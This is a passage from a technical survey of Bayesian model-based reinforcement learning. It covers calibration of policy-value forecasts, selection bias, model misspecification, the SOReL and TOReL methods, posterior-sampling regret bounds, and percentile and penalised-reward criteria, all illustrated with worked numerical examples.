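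*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) builds on a link between one-step predictions and posteriors that goes back to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the observations carries no information, the one-step predictions and how they change as data arrive determine the posterior. For example, the certain buyer always puts a machine's chance of surviving the next step at 94%, while the unsure buyer puts it at 96.8% after watching the machine survive 20 steps.

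One can sample from a posterior without writing down a prior by repeatedly simulating an observation from the current prediction, adding it to the data, and updating the prediction. If the unsure buyer does this for a long series of machines from one maker, the prediction settles at 0.90 in half of the runs and at 0.98 in the other half, while the certain buyer's prediction never changes. So one has to check both that predictions are right on average and that they respond to data by the right amount.

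### What a credible interval promises

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, distinguish two kinds of coverage that one might expect from it. Applied to a policy's value, the kind it does guarantee is

$$\Pr\left(V^{\pi,P}(s) \in C(D)\right) = 0.95, \qquad P \sim p(P), \quad D \sim p(D \mid P)$$

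where $C(D)$ is the interval computed from data $D$. Nature draws an environment from the prior, the environment generates data, and the interval contains the true value 95% of the time. This must hold because the posterior probability is 95% for every dataset, so it is also 95% on average over datasets.

The other kind is coverage in each fixed environment, which frequentist confidence intervals provide but credible intervals don't guarantee. In the workshop, a uniform prior and 14 observed working nights give 90% credible intervals for the breakdown rate. The value falls steadily as that rate rises, so converting the intervals to values doesn't change their coverage.

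| True breakdown rate | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 19% | 84% |
| Average over the uniform prior | 90% |

For a machine that breaks once in 500 nights, the 90% interval always misses the true value, which is 4.98. Even with no breakdowns in the data, the interval runs from 3.67 to 4.97. A miss of 0.01 is harmless, but if all of an owner's machines were this reliable, none of the 90% intervals would contain the true value.

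With plenty of data, the prior stops mattering, and credible intervals have about the right coverage in each fixed environment too. Haußmann and colleagues add that the model must be well specified.

### Picking the best-looking policy

A planner never reports the value of a policy chosen at random. It reports the value of the policy that looked best, and this seems bound to exaggerate. For an exact Bayesian it does not. Let $m(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi,P} \mid D]$ be the posterior mean value of policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi(D)$ be the policy that the planner picks after seeing the data. Once $D$ is known, $\hat\pi(D)$ is just one particular policy, so

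$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\hat\pi(D),P} \mid D\right] = m\left(\hat\pi(D), D\right)$$

The forecast for the winner is right on average, however many policies it beat. The same reasoning applies to its credible interval.

Suppose the true values of a hundred policies are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Someone tries each policy once, and the score has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best score is about 85 on average, but the policy that earned it has a true value of only about 68. A Bayesian who knows the distribution of true values moves every score halfway back to 50, and so forecasts about 68 for the winner without any further correction for luck.

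The argument has four premises:

- The prior matches the way environments arise.
- The model class contains the true environment.
- The inference is exact.
- The choice of policy uses only the data on which the posterior is based.

### When the prior is wrong

Now suppose that all the policies are worth 50, but the Bayesian still assumes that their values vary with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the forecast for the winner, with 90% credible intervals.

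| Policies compared | Average overestimate | Coverage for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 90% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | Below 0.01% |

For a single policy picked in advance, the wrong prior does not make the forecasts overconfident, and the intervals are in fact too wide. With the same prior, calibration fails almost completely when a planner compares a thousand policies. Checking the forecasts of a few arbitrary policies would therefore not have revealed the problem.

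Planners that optimise a neural network's weights implicitly compare far more than a thousand policies, and their priors are rougher than this one. The uniform Dirichlet prior for the hospital records could make rarely tried treatments look better than they are, and a planner that maximises value will favour them.

### When the model class is wrong

Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into four parts: variability in training, variability from limited data, model misspecification, and a shift between the training conditions and the conditions of use. More data from the same source reduces only the variability from limited data. If the model class is misspecified, more data narrows the posterior around the best model in the class, even though that model is wrong.

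For example, a robot might earn 10 points per second for each metre per second of speed and lose one point per second for each watt it uses. At speed $v$ it uses $1 + v^2$ watts, but its model assumes that power is a linear function of speed. With unlimited data at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, the fitted line is $4v - 7/3$, which is wrong by at most 0.67 watts at those speeds, and the posterior has zero width.

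The model predicts a reward of $6v + 7/3$ points per second at speed $v$, so the planner picks the robot's top speed of 10 and forecasts 62.3 points per second. The robot actually earns −1 point per second at that speed. The best speed is 5, which earns 24 points per second.

This is a simple case of model exploitation. The search chose a speed far from the data, where the model most understated the power needed. If the line had instead overstated the power needed at high speed, the planner would have stayed slow, and nobody would have discovered the mistake. Forecasts for chosen policies are therefore too high more often than too low, even if the model errs equally often in both directions.

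A posterior that widened away from the training data would protect the robot, but this widening is not guaranteed. Haußmann and colleagues note that it depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for new data that resembles the training data.

### When the inference is approximate

Variational methods and the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable parameters, do not recover the true posterior. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the resulting credible intervals may be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

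With a small ensemble, a planner that prefers safe policies can underestimate the risk of the policy it chooses. Suppose there are a hundred policies, each of which fails in a different 10% of the environments that the posterior allows. With five models drawn from that posterior, about 59 of the policies will not fail in any of them. The planner will choose one of the 59 and estimate its risk of failure as zero, when the risk is 10%.

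Simulation noise adds another error. Suppose a planner compares a thousand equally good policies using 20 rollouts each, and the standard deviation of a return is 20. The highest average will overestimate its policy's return by about 14. This error is easy to remove by running fresh rollouts for that policy, but fresh rollouts from the same five models don't correct for the missing environments.

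### When the choice uses other information

The forecast no longer applies if someone picks the policy using information that the posterior leaves out. The unsure buyer thinks a machine is worth 21.4 on average and would pay 18. A seller who knows the makes will offer only the weak ones at that price, so the buyer will always get a machine worth 9.2. The posterior was correct for a machine chosen at random, but the buyer failed to update it on the seller's offer, which was evidence about the make.

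In research, the extra information used for tuning usually comes from the test environment, as it did for two of NEUBAY's settings. This kind of tuning tends to favour policies that really are good, so it is more likely to make a forecast too low than too high.

None of the four premises holds exactly in a realistic problem, and how much this matters has to be measured. Mannor and colleagues' estimate of the return of the mailing policy that looked best was 6.3% too high, even with over a million observations.

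### How SOReL makes a forecast

SOReL, which Fellows and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, is an unusually direct attempt to forecast a policy's return before anyone deploys it. It uses only a fixed dataset, for the forecast and for all tuning. Its procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics networks with randomised priors. For the robot tasks, SOReL trains ten and keeps the best eight.
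2. Choose the ensemble's settings using a measure called the posterior information loss.
3. For each candidate setting of the policy learner, train a policy with memory on rollouts in models sampled from the ensemble.
4. Simulate each trained policy in sampled models and take the median return.
5. Keep the policy with the highest median, and use that median as the forecast.

The posterior information loss (PIL) is

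$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here $P^*$ is the true environment, $\theta$ are the parameters of a sampled model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost by using the model in place of $P^*$. The distribution $\rho$ covers the states and actions that the policy visits in $P^*$, with more weight on early ones because an early error affects every later prediction.

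When the next state is a single number with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the rewards are known, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{I} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\frac{(\bar\mu - \mu^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]}_{\mathcal{E}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mu_\theta)}{2\sigma^2}\right]}_{\mathcal{V}}$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is one model's mean prediction, $\bar\mu$ the average over models and $\mu^*$ the true mean. SOReL looks for settings that make the sum small while keeping $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ about equal. The second condition follows from the promise of a correct posterior. If the true environment is like one more draw from the posterior, its average squared distance from the posterior mean equals the posterior variance. If $\mathcal{E}$ is much larger than $\mathcal{V}$, the ensemble is overconfident.

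This is a better check than testing whether one-step predictions are calibrated, because it isolates the epistemic uncertainty. It would catch the buyer who is certain, for whom $\mathcal{V}$ is zero. But $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ don't depend on whether the errors in different states are independent or shared. In the row of 25 cells, that distinction changed the uncertainty about the total time by a factor of five.

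The estimate that SOReL can compute also differs from the definition in two ways. It averages over held-out transitions from the dataset instead of the states that the policy visits. It also compares predictions with recorded next states, which include noise in a noisy environment, because the true mean $\mu^*$ is unknown.

Fellows and colleagues use the median because a few extreme models can't distort it. When returns are skewed, however, the median can be far from the mean. For the unrepaired machine, the median return is 13.1 and the mean is 21.4. A median that overstates the mean is more dangerous. For example, a policy that earns 100 nine times out of ten and loses 500 otherwise has a median return of 100 but a mean of 40.

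### What the regret theorem assumes

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best possible in the true environment. Fellows and colleagues prove that for the policy with the highest average value under the posterior,

$$\text{Regret} \le 2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\mathcal{I}^\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

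Like the simulation lemma, this bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a PIL of 0.001 allows a regret of 62 out of a possible 100, and a PIL of 0.01 makes the bound useless. The supremum is also an obstacle because it covers every policy, including those that visit regions with no data.

A companion theorem states that the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{d/((1-\gamma)N)}$ for $N$ observations and $d$ parameters, which is the best possible rate for models of this kind. It assumes that:

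- some setting of the parameters reproduces the true environment exactly
- the likelihood is a smooth function of the parameters, with finitely many best settings and clear curvature around each
- the prior is smooth and gives weight to every setting
- averages over the data converge to averages over the states that the policy visits

Fellows and colleagues call the assumption of a perfect model their strictest, and they extend the theorem to cases where it doesn't hold. In those cases, the regret may not fall to zero even with unlimited data. The remaining regret depends on how far the best model is from the truth and includes a term for any failure to find the best policy.

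The theorem's other assumptions are also demanding. The last one in effect requires data that cover the policy's own states well, which offline data often don't. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, but the dynamics networks in the experiments use ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Networks with redundant parameters usually lack the required curvature because their likelihood is flat in some directions.

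The theorem gives little reason to trust a particular forecast from SOReL. The constant in the rate is unknown, and Fellows and colleagues say that such bounds are of limited practical use for judging a finite dataset. The proof bounds the error of the mean forecast as an intermediate step, but it doesn't establish whether an interval around that forecast has the right coverage.

### SOReL against fitted Q evaluation

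Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value from data that another policy collected. Importance sampling weights each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) instead trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to match the target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the new policy's action in the next state. FQE needs no dynamics model, but by itself it gives only a point estimate.

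Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on two small control problems and on three standard MuJoCo robot tasks (half-cheetah, hopper and walker), simulated in Brax. They collected their own datasets of poor, middling and expert behaviour and forecast returns from progressively larger parts of them. They then ran each policy in the true environment, with three random seeds.

On the half-cheetah, SOReL's forecasts were wrong by 120 on average and FQE's by 470. On the hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. Over the two tasks together, SOReL's error was 19% of FQE's, which supports the claim that it was less than a quarter, though on the half-cheetah alone it was just over a quarter. FQE often overestimated returns or became unstable with little data. When SOReL was wrong with little data, it tended to underestimate returns, which is safer than overestimating them.

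The difference is large, but the comparison favoured SOReL in several ways. The half-cheetah average leaves out the dataset sizes at which $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ were out of balance, a criterion taken from SOReL's own diagnostic. SOReL's rollouts used hard-coded rules for ending an episode, which matters for a hopper because its return depends largely on when it falls. The broad datasets also avoided the hardest problem in off-policy evaluation, a policy that reaches states and actions the data don't cover. FQE cannot evaluate a policy with memory, so the comparison reset the policy's memory at every step, which handicapped both methods.

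The forecasts ranked policies well. Across settings of the policy learner, the correlation between forecast and real return was 0.93 on the half-cheetah and 0.70 on the hopper. These tests made limited use of SOReL's selection step, because Fellows and colleagues tuned the policy learner on one dataset size and one seed per task and reused the settings elsewhere. Most of the forecasts were therefore for policies whose settings had not been chosen on the same data.

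### The check on SOReL's range

Fellows and colleagues also report that the real returns consistently fell inside the predicted range once the PIL was calibrated. The range is the spread of returns across rollouts in environments sampled from the ensemble. The paper does not assign the range a probability, such as 90%, or report what fraction of the real returns fell inside it.

A range of this kind is easy to satisfy because it includes the luck of individual rollouts. The certain buyer, who has no epistemic uncertainty, could simulate 100 machines with $p = 0.94$, and their returns would typically run from 1 to about 57. Both possible values, 9.2 and 33.6, lie well inside that range, so the certain buyer would pass the test. A sharper test would compare the real average return with quantiles of the average returns in the sampled models.

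The range also depends on whether each rollout uses the same sampled model throughout. In the main description, the policy acts in environments sampled from the posterior, which suggests one model per rollout. But the implementation notes describe sampling a model and then a transition, which could mean a new model at every step. If so, the range would leave out much of the long-run epistemic uncertainty.

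The width of the range was still informative. It was wide for small half-cheetah datasets and narrowed with more data. On the hopper it stayed wide even though the PIL was calibrated, so a user would have known from the width not to rely on the forecast.

### TOReL

TOReL applies the same idea to policies that other offline algorithms produce. It trains an ensemble of models, uses them to simulate the policies, and picks the algorithm settings with the highest predicted return. The predictions only have to rank the policies correctly. Fellows and colleagues do not expect them to be accurate, because the other algorithms don't train their policies to cope with model uncertainty.

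In 18 of 28 combinations of dataset and algorithm, the predictions had a strong, statistically significant positive correlation with the real returns. For ReBRAC, a model-free algorithm with 56 settings to compare, the correlation was at least 0.78 on seven of eight datasets. For IQL, another model-free algorithm, it was mostly weak, but the tests had little power because there were only nine settings per dataset. The correlation was significantly negative in one case, at −0.53 for MOReL, a model-based algorithm, on a walker dataset.

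TOReL also did well against off-policy evaluation. On ten combinations where both were possible, TOReL had a strong, significant correlation in six, FQE in four, and each of three other methods in at most one. The policies TOReL chose did at least as well as those chosen by any of the four methods. Tuning ReBRAC by trial and error in the true environment took between 5,000 and 36,000 extra interactions to match TOReL on four datasets, and did not match it on a fifth. These are single runs without error bars, because repeating about 2,000 experiments would have taken too many resources.

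TOReL's good rankings make it useful for choosing settings, but they don't show that its forecasts are calibrated, because forecasts that were double the true returns would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

### Coverage in tests on medical data

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the coverage of 95% credible intervals for policy values. Their policies select which measurements to take next, such as which blood tests to order for a patient who may have sepsis. A policy's value depends on the cost of the tests and on how much uncertainty about the diagnosis remains at the end, measured by entropy.

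Here too, a policy's value under the average model differs from the average of its values under each plausible model. Suppose a patient's chance of having the disease is either 10% or 90%, and limited data make both equally plausible. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy is only 0.47 bits whether the true chance is 10% or 90%. An estimate based on the averaged prediction therefore undervalues tests that rarely appear in the records. Kobayashi and colleagues correct this by computing the entropy in each posterior draw and then averaging.

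Their predictions come from a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets, and they obtain the posterior from the way its predictions change as data arrive. If $\Delta_k$ is the vector of changes in the predictions after observation $k$, the posterior covariance of the predictions is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (k\Delta_k)(k\Delta_k)^\top$$

For a coin, the $k$-th flip changes the estimated probability of heads by about $1/k$ times the flip's deviation from the average. Multiplying the change by $k$ cancels the $1/k$ factor, and the formula then gives the usual variance of a proportion. The off-diagonal entries show which predictions change together.

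One study compared estimators on 1,000 datasets for each of three kinds of synthetic environment, where the true values were computable. One estimator drew the predictions for different patients jointly, using the whole covariance matrix. Another used the same variances but drew each patient's prediction separately. Their point estimates were almost identical, but the joint version had much better coverage.

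The reason is the same as in the row of 25 cells. Suppose the entropy for each of 200 patients is uncertain by 0.1 bits. If the errors are independent, the average is uncertain by 0.007 bits. If all the patients share the same error, the average is uncertain by 0.1 bits, which is 14 times as much. Bootstrap resampling also gave intervals with too little coverage.

These synthetic tests were designed to satisfy most of the premises. The test environments came from the same ranges as the training environments, and the estimators received the true probabilities that a measurement was missing. The tests therefore measured coverage averaged over the prior, which is the kind of coverage a credible interval is meant to have. Some methods still fell short, which is good evidence that approximate inference alone can spoil coverage. The tests provide less evidence about long horizons or selection,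 since each policy took a single acquisition step and measured randomly chosen features rather than the ones that looked best.

On real intensive-care records, the joint method also had strong coverage, but better intervals did not lead to better policy choices. The "true" values in that test were themselves estimates that the uncorrected method produced from 10,000 records. On two public datasets, one of incomes and one of house prices, the estimators ranked pairs of policies correctly less than half the time. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the better policies led to rarer combinations of measurements, whose value the estimators understated most.

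### Few policies to check against

A single dataset can provide thousands of checks on one-step predictions, but deploying a policy provides only one imprecise check on a forecast of its value. Returns from a sturdy machine have a variance of 548, so estimating their mean with a standard error of 1 would take 548 runs.

Estimating the coverage of 95% intervals to within five percentage points takes about 73 independent forecasts, but SOReL's tests had only 15, from five tasks with three seeds each. Even if all 15 returns had fallen inside genuine 95% intervals, a true coverage of 82% would remain plausible. Including forecasts from several dataset sizes doesn't help much, because the larger datasets contain the smaller ones and so the forecasts aren't independent.

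Testing many policies in one environment doesn't give independent checks. If a robot's model underestimates friction, the errors in its forecasts for all the policies that drive fast will be correlated. Measuring coverage averaged over the prior requires many environments, which in practice are simulated. Drawing them from the prior tests whether the inference works, but assumes the prior is right.

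Records from real deployments would also test the prior, but they are a biased sample. A company that deploys only the policies with high forecasts can find out whether those forecasts were too high, but not whether the policies it rejected would have done better than predicted.

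## Choosing a policy under uncertainty about its value

A delivery robot can reach the far bank of a river by a long road or by a bridge it has never crossed. The robot's posterior over models gives a distribution over each route's value. Even if both distributions are right, the better choice also depends on whether the robot will make the trip again and how much a failure would matter.

### Six rules and two routes

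Suppose the road is worth 54 or 58 with equal probability, so its value has a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 2. The bridge is worth 100 if it is in good repair (30%), 50 if the robot has to creep across (60%) and 0 if it gives way (10%). That gives a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. The two routes' values are independent. Write $V^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in an environment drawn from the posterior. These are the common rules for choosing $\pi$:

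- The mean rule maximises $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi]$. It suits someone who cares only about the average outcome, and it ignores the spread.
- Optimism maximises $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi] + \beta\,\mathrm{sd}(V^\pi)$ with $\beta > 0$. It uses the mean and the width, and it makes the agent explore policies that might be very good.
- Posterior sampling draws one environment $\tilde P$ and maximises $V^{\pi,\tilde P}$. It also serves exploration. It uses the joint distribution of all the values, since it picks each policy as often as that policy is the best one.
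- The percentile criterion maximises the number $y$ for which $\Pr(V^\pi \ge y) \ge 1 - \delta$. It uses one point in the lower tail, which serves as a guarantee.
- The robust criterion maximises $\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi,P}$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of plausible environments. It protects against the worst of them and ignores the others.
- A penalised reward replaces $r$ with $r - \lambda u$ at every simulated step, where $u(s,a)$ measures the model's uncertainty there. It keeps the planner where the model is reliable, and it does not use the value distribution at all.

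For the penalty, suppose that $u$ adds up to 1 along the road and to 20 across the bridge.

| Rule | Road | Bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56 | 60 | Bridge |
| Optimism, $\beta = 1$ | 58 | 90 | Bridge |
| Posterior sampling | 54 or 58 | 0, 50 or 100 | Bridge 30% of the time |
| 5% percentile | 54 | 0 | Road |
| Worst plausible environment | 54 | 0 | Road |
| Penalised reward | $56 - \lambda$ | $60 - 20\lambda$ | Road if $\lambda > 0.21$ |

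The bridge has the higher mean return, but posterior sampling usually selects the road because the bridge is better only if it is in good repair. If the road were worth 6 more in every environment, the mean rule would switch to the road, but optimism would still select the bridge.

Unlike the other rules, the penalty can be wrongly large when the model is unsure only between equally good next states. The local term in the original uncertainty Bellman equation has the same problem.

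### Planning with a frozen belief and planning to learn

Most planners freeze the belief. They compute a policy from what the agent believes now and update the belief only after acting. With belief $b$ and known rewards, the Bellman equation for the best policy is

$$V_b(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\,V_b(s')\right]$$

where $P_b$ holds the posterior mean probabilities. The planner is therefore solving the posterior-mean model, which Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, call the mean MDP.

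In Bayes-adaptive planning, the agent expects to learn while acting. The belief becomes part of the state, and every simulated transition updates it. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the equation as

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s',b')\right], \qquad b' = \mathrm{BU}(s,b,a,s')$$

where BU stands for a Bayesian update. The transition probabilities are the same as before. Only the belief inside the next value has changed.

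That change is enough to correct the posterior-mean model's error about the unrepaired machine. With only one policy to evaluate, the equation needs no maximisation. After the machine survives one step, the probability that it is the sturdy make rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and the mean value rises from 21.4 to 21.9. The equation then gives $1 + 0.99 \times 0.94 \times 21.9 = 21.4$, which is the mean of the value distribution. Keeping the belief frozen gives 14.4.

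Planning to learn also changes decisions. In the version where the road is worth 6 more, with a mean of 62, suppose that one crossing reveals the bridge's condition. A robot with a frozen belief takes the road on every trip and never learns that condition. A Bayes-adaptive robot with many trips ahead tries the bridge first, earning 2 less on average than it would on the road. On each later trip it earns $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 62 = 73.4$ on average, 11.4 more than if it always took the road. A robot that already knew the bridge's condition would average 73.4 from the first trip. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* notes that a Bayes-adaptive policy's expected return can't exceed what is achievable with full knowledge of the environment.

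The Bayes-adaptive equation is intractable in general. Every transition adds to a robot's data, so it rarely holds the same belief twice, even though it often returns to the same place. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives this as a reason agents must approximate. With 10 states and 4 actions, each step has 40 combinations of action and next state, so a search 10 steps deep has about $10^{16}$ branches.

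*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* replaces the full tree with simulations. Each simulation draws one environment at the root and uses it throughout, so the search never updates a belief. The actions still depend on the simulated history, which lets the planner account for learning. In larger problems, even tracking the belief is intractable. *VariBASed* (2026) approximates both the belief and the policy with neural networks, which take a lot of compute to train but little to run.

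### Posterior sampling and its regret

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an environment $P_k$ from the posterior and computes the best policy $\pi_k$ for it. The agent follows $\pi_k$ until the episode ends, then updates the posterior.

The reason this works is surprisingly short. Given the data so far, the sampled environment and the true one, $P^*$, have the same distribution, so their best achievable values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore

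$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_k,P_k} - V^{\pi_k,P^*}\right]$$

The agent loses reward only to the extent that the policy it chooses has a higher return in the sampled environment than in the real one. Running that policy produces the data that would show this difference.

Posterior sampling can still explore wastefully. Suppose a reward of 10 is always behind the same one of ten doors, and reading a sign that names the door reduces the agent's reward by 1. The agent plans in each sampled environment as if it knew where the prize was, so it sees no benefit in reading the sign. It instead tries a new door in each episode until it finds the prize, which takes 4.5 misses on average and loses 45 in reward, while a Bayes-adaptive agent reads the sign and loses 1.

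How much can posterior sampling lose in total? Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled a question that earlier work had left as a conjecture. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the regret averaged over the prior is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The square-root term is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee a lower rate against every prior.

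The theorem assumes that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior, and that the agent samples an environment from the posterior and solves it exactly. The prior can be any distribution. An earlier proof for arbitrary priors gave a bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, and sharper results needed conditions such as independent beliefs about different states, which rule out pooled data and shared network weights. The proof was difficult because a sampled environment's transitions are correlated with its own values. Goo and Hong dealt with this by comparing both the sampled and true environments with the observed transition frequencies, and bounding each difference separately.

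The benchmark applies to environments whose dynamics can change between steps of an episode. If the dynamics stay the same, as they do in most of the problems discussed here, the best possible rate is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, and the theorem does not show that posterior sampling attains it. The bound is also of little use for short experiments. With $S = 10$, $A = 4$, $H = 20$, and all constants and logarithms set to 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 11,000 episodes.

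For robots with continuous states, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* proves a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ over $T$ total steps. Here $\gamma_T$ is the expected information gain, which measures how much one expects to learn about the dynamics from the data. Regret per step goes to zero if $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. Earlier bounds grew faster, needed very smooth kernels, or ignored that Gaussian noise can push the state arbitrarily far. The new proof shows that, with high probability, the visited states stay within a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with $T$.

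The theorem requires a known, bounded reward, bounded actions and normally distributed noise of known variance. The dynamics must be a draw from the agent's Gaussian process prior, with a kernel that is bounded and at least mildly smooth. The agent must also be able to find the best policy for each environment it samples. Walking robots fit these assumptions poorly because their contacts are abrupt.

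Both results average over the prior, so neither gives a guarantee in an environment that the prior considered very unlikely.

### Optimism without trusting early rewards

The optimistic rule needs the standard deviation of the value, which variance recursions try to supply. A simpler approach adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward at every step and plans with a frozen belief. Ma and Lee object that the reward estimate is itself unreliable when the agent knows little. Their algorithm, EUBRL, moves weight between the two:

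$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}(s,a) = (1 - p_u)\,r_b(s,a) + p_u\,\mathcal{E}_b(s,a), \qquad p_u = \frac{\mathcal{E}_b(s,a)}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}$$

where $r_b$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}_b$ the epistemic uncertainty and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ its largest possible value.

Suppose $\mathcal{E}_b = 1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries and $\mathcal{E}_{\max} = 1$. After one try, EUBRL assigns the action a reward of 1 regardless of the observed reward. Adding an ordinary bonus of the same size would give 2 to an action with an observed reward of 1 and 1 to an action with an observed reward of 0, so chance in a single try would influence which action the agent explores. After 100 tries, EUBRL uses 90% of the estimated reward plus 0.01.

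Ma and Lee prove that, with high probability, the regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

again without logarithmic factors. This holds in every finite environment with bounded rewards, not just on average over a prior. It matches the known lower limit once $T$ reaches $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$, which is 400,000 steps for 10 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. They also bound the number of steps at which the policy falls short of the best by more than a chosen amount. For a shortfall of 1 in the same problem, with rewards of at most 1, the leading term is 40 million steps. These are worst-case figures. In experiments with rare rewards, long horizons and random outcomes, EUBRL explored more efficiently than the alternatives. The Bayesian version of the theorem covers priors that the data soon outweigh, including some with correlated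 beliefs.

Guarantees for optimism in continuous environments usually assume a calibrated model. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) study an agent that shares its environment with an opponent, such as a driver who refuses to let it merge. The agent considers every dynamics function within $\beta$ standard deviations of the model's mean prediction, and evaluates policies under both the best and the worst of these functions. The proof assumes calibration, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within that band everywhere. Ganguly and colleagues warn that without calibration, epistemic uncertainty does not provably guide exploration.

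Widening the band by raising $\beta$ would satisfy the assumption, but the regret bound contains a factor of $\beta^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The released Robotic World Model's one-step errors averaged 8.3 times its predicted spread. Setting $\beta = 8.3$ would still not cover the larger errors, and over ten steps it would contribute a factor of more than a billion to the bound.

### Low percentiles and worst cases

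When failure has serious consequences, the lower tail of a policy's return distribution is more informative than the mean. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives two advantages of the percentile criterion: model errors are less likely to make the policy fail catastrophically, and the optimised $y$ is a high-confidence lower bound on the true expected return.

A percentile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If the bridge gave way in 4% of plausible environments instead of 10%, its 5th percentile would be 50 whether a fall earned 0 or −1,000. The average of the worst 5% of values would be lower if a fall earned −1,000.

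Optimising a percentile is also hard. Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that it is NP-hard in general, so many methods solve a robust problem instead. They maximise the worst-case value over a set $\mathcal{P}$ that contains the true environment with high probability. The set can't include every environment that is possible under the posterior, because a Dirichlet prior with positive parameters leaves every next state possible, and the worst case would then send the robot to the worst cell at every step.

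The set is usually made rectangular to keep the computation manageable. In a rectangular set, the worst-case transitions are chosen separately for each state-action pair, which can greatly exaggerate the danger. In the row of 25 cells with independent beliefs, the expected crossing time was uncertain by 5 seconds, so there is a 95% chance that it is at most 8 seconds above the estimate. For a rectangular set to contain all 25 true averages with 95% probability, its limit for each cell must be about 2.9 seconds above that cell's estimate. In the worst case, every cell is at its limit at once, and the expected crossing time is 72 seconds above the estimate.

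*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that sets built from Bayesian credible regions can be suboptimal for the percentile criterion, even when their size is optimised. A set gives a valid guarantee if its worst value is below the true value often enough. It doesn't need to contain the true environment to do this, so it can be much smaller.

### MOPO's penalty

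Penalised rewards are easier to use with neural networks. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive theirs much as in the simulation lemma. The lemma assumes the largest one-step error everywhere, but they add up the errors over the discounted visits that the policy makes in the model, written $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}$. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true expected return and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ the return under the model, and suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. With non-negative rewards and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, it follows that

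$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi), \qquad \epsilon_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}[u(s,a)]$$

The right-hand side is the return in the model when the reward is $r - \lambda u$, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\left[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right]$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. MOPO should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is accurate along that policy's trajectories.

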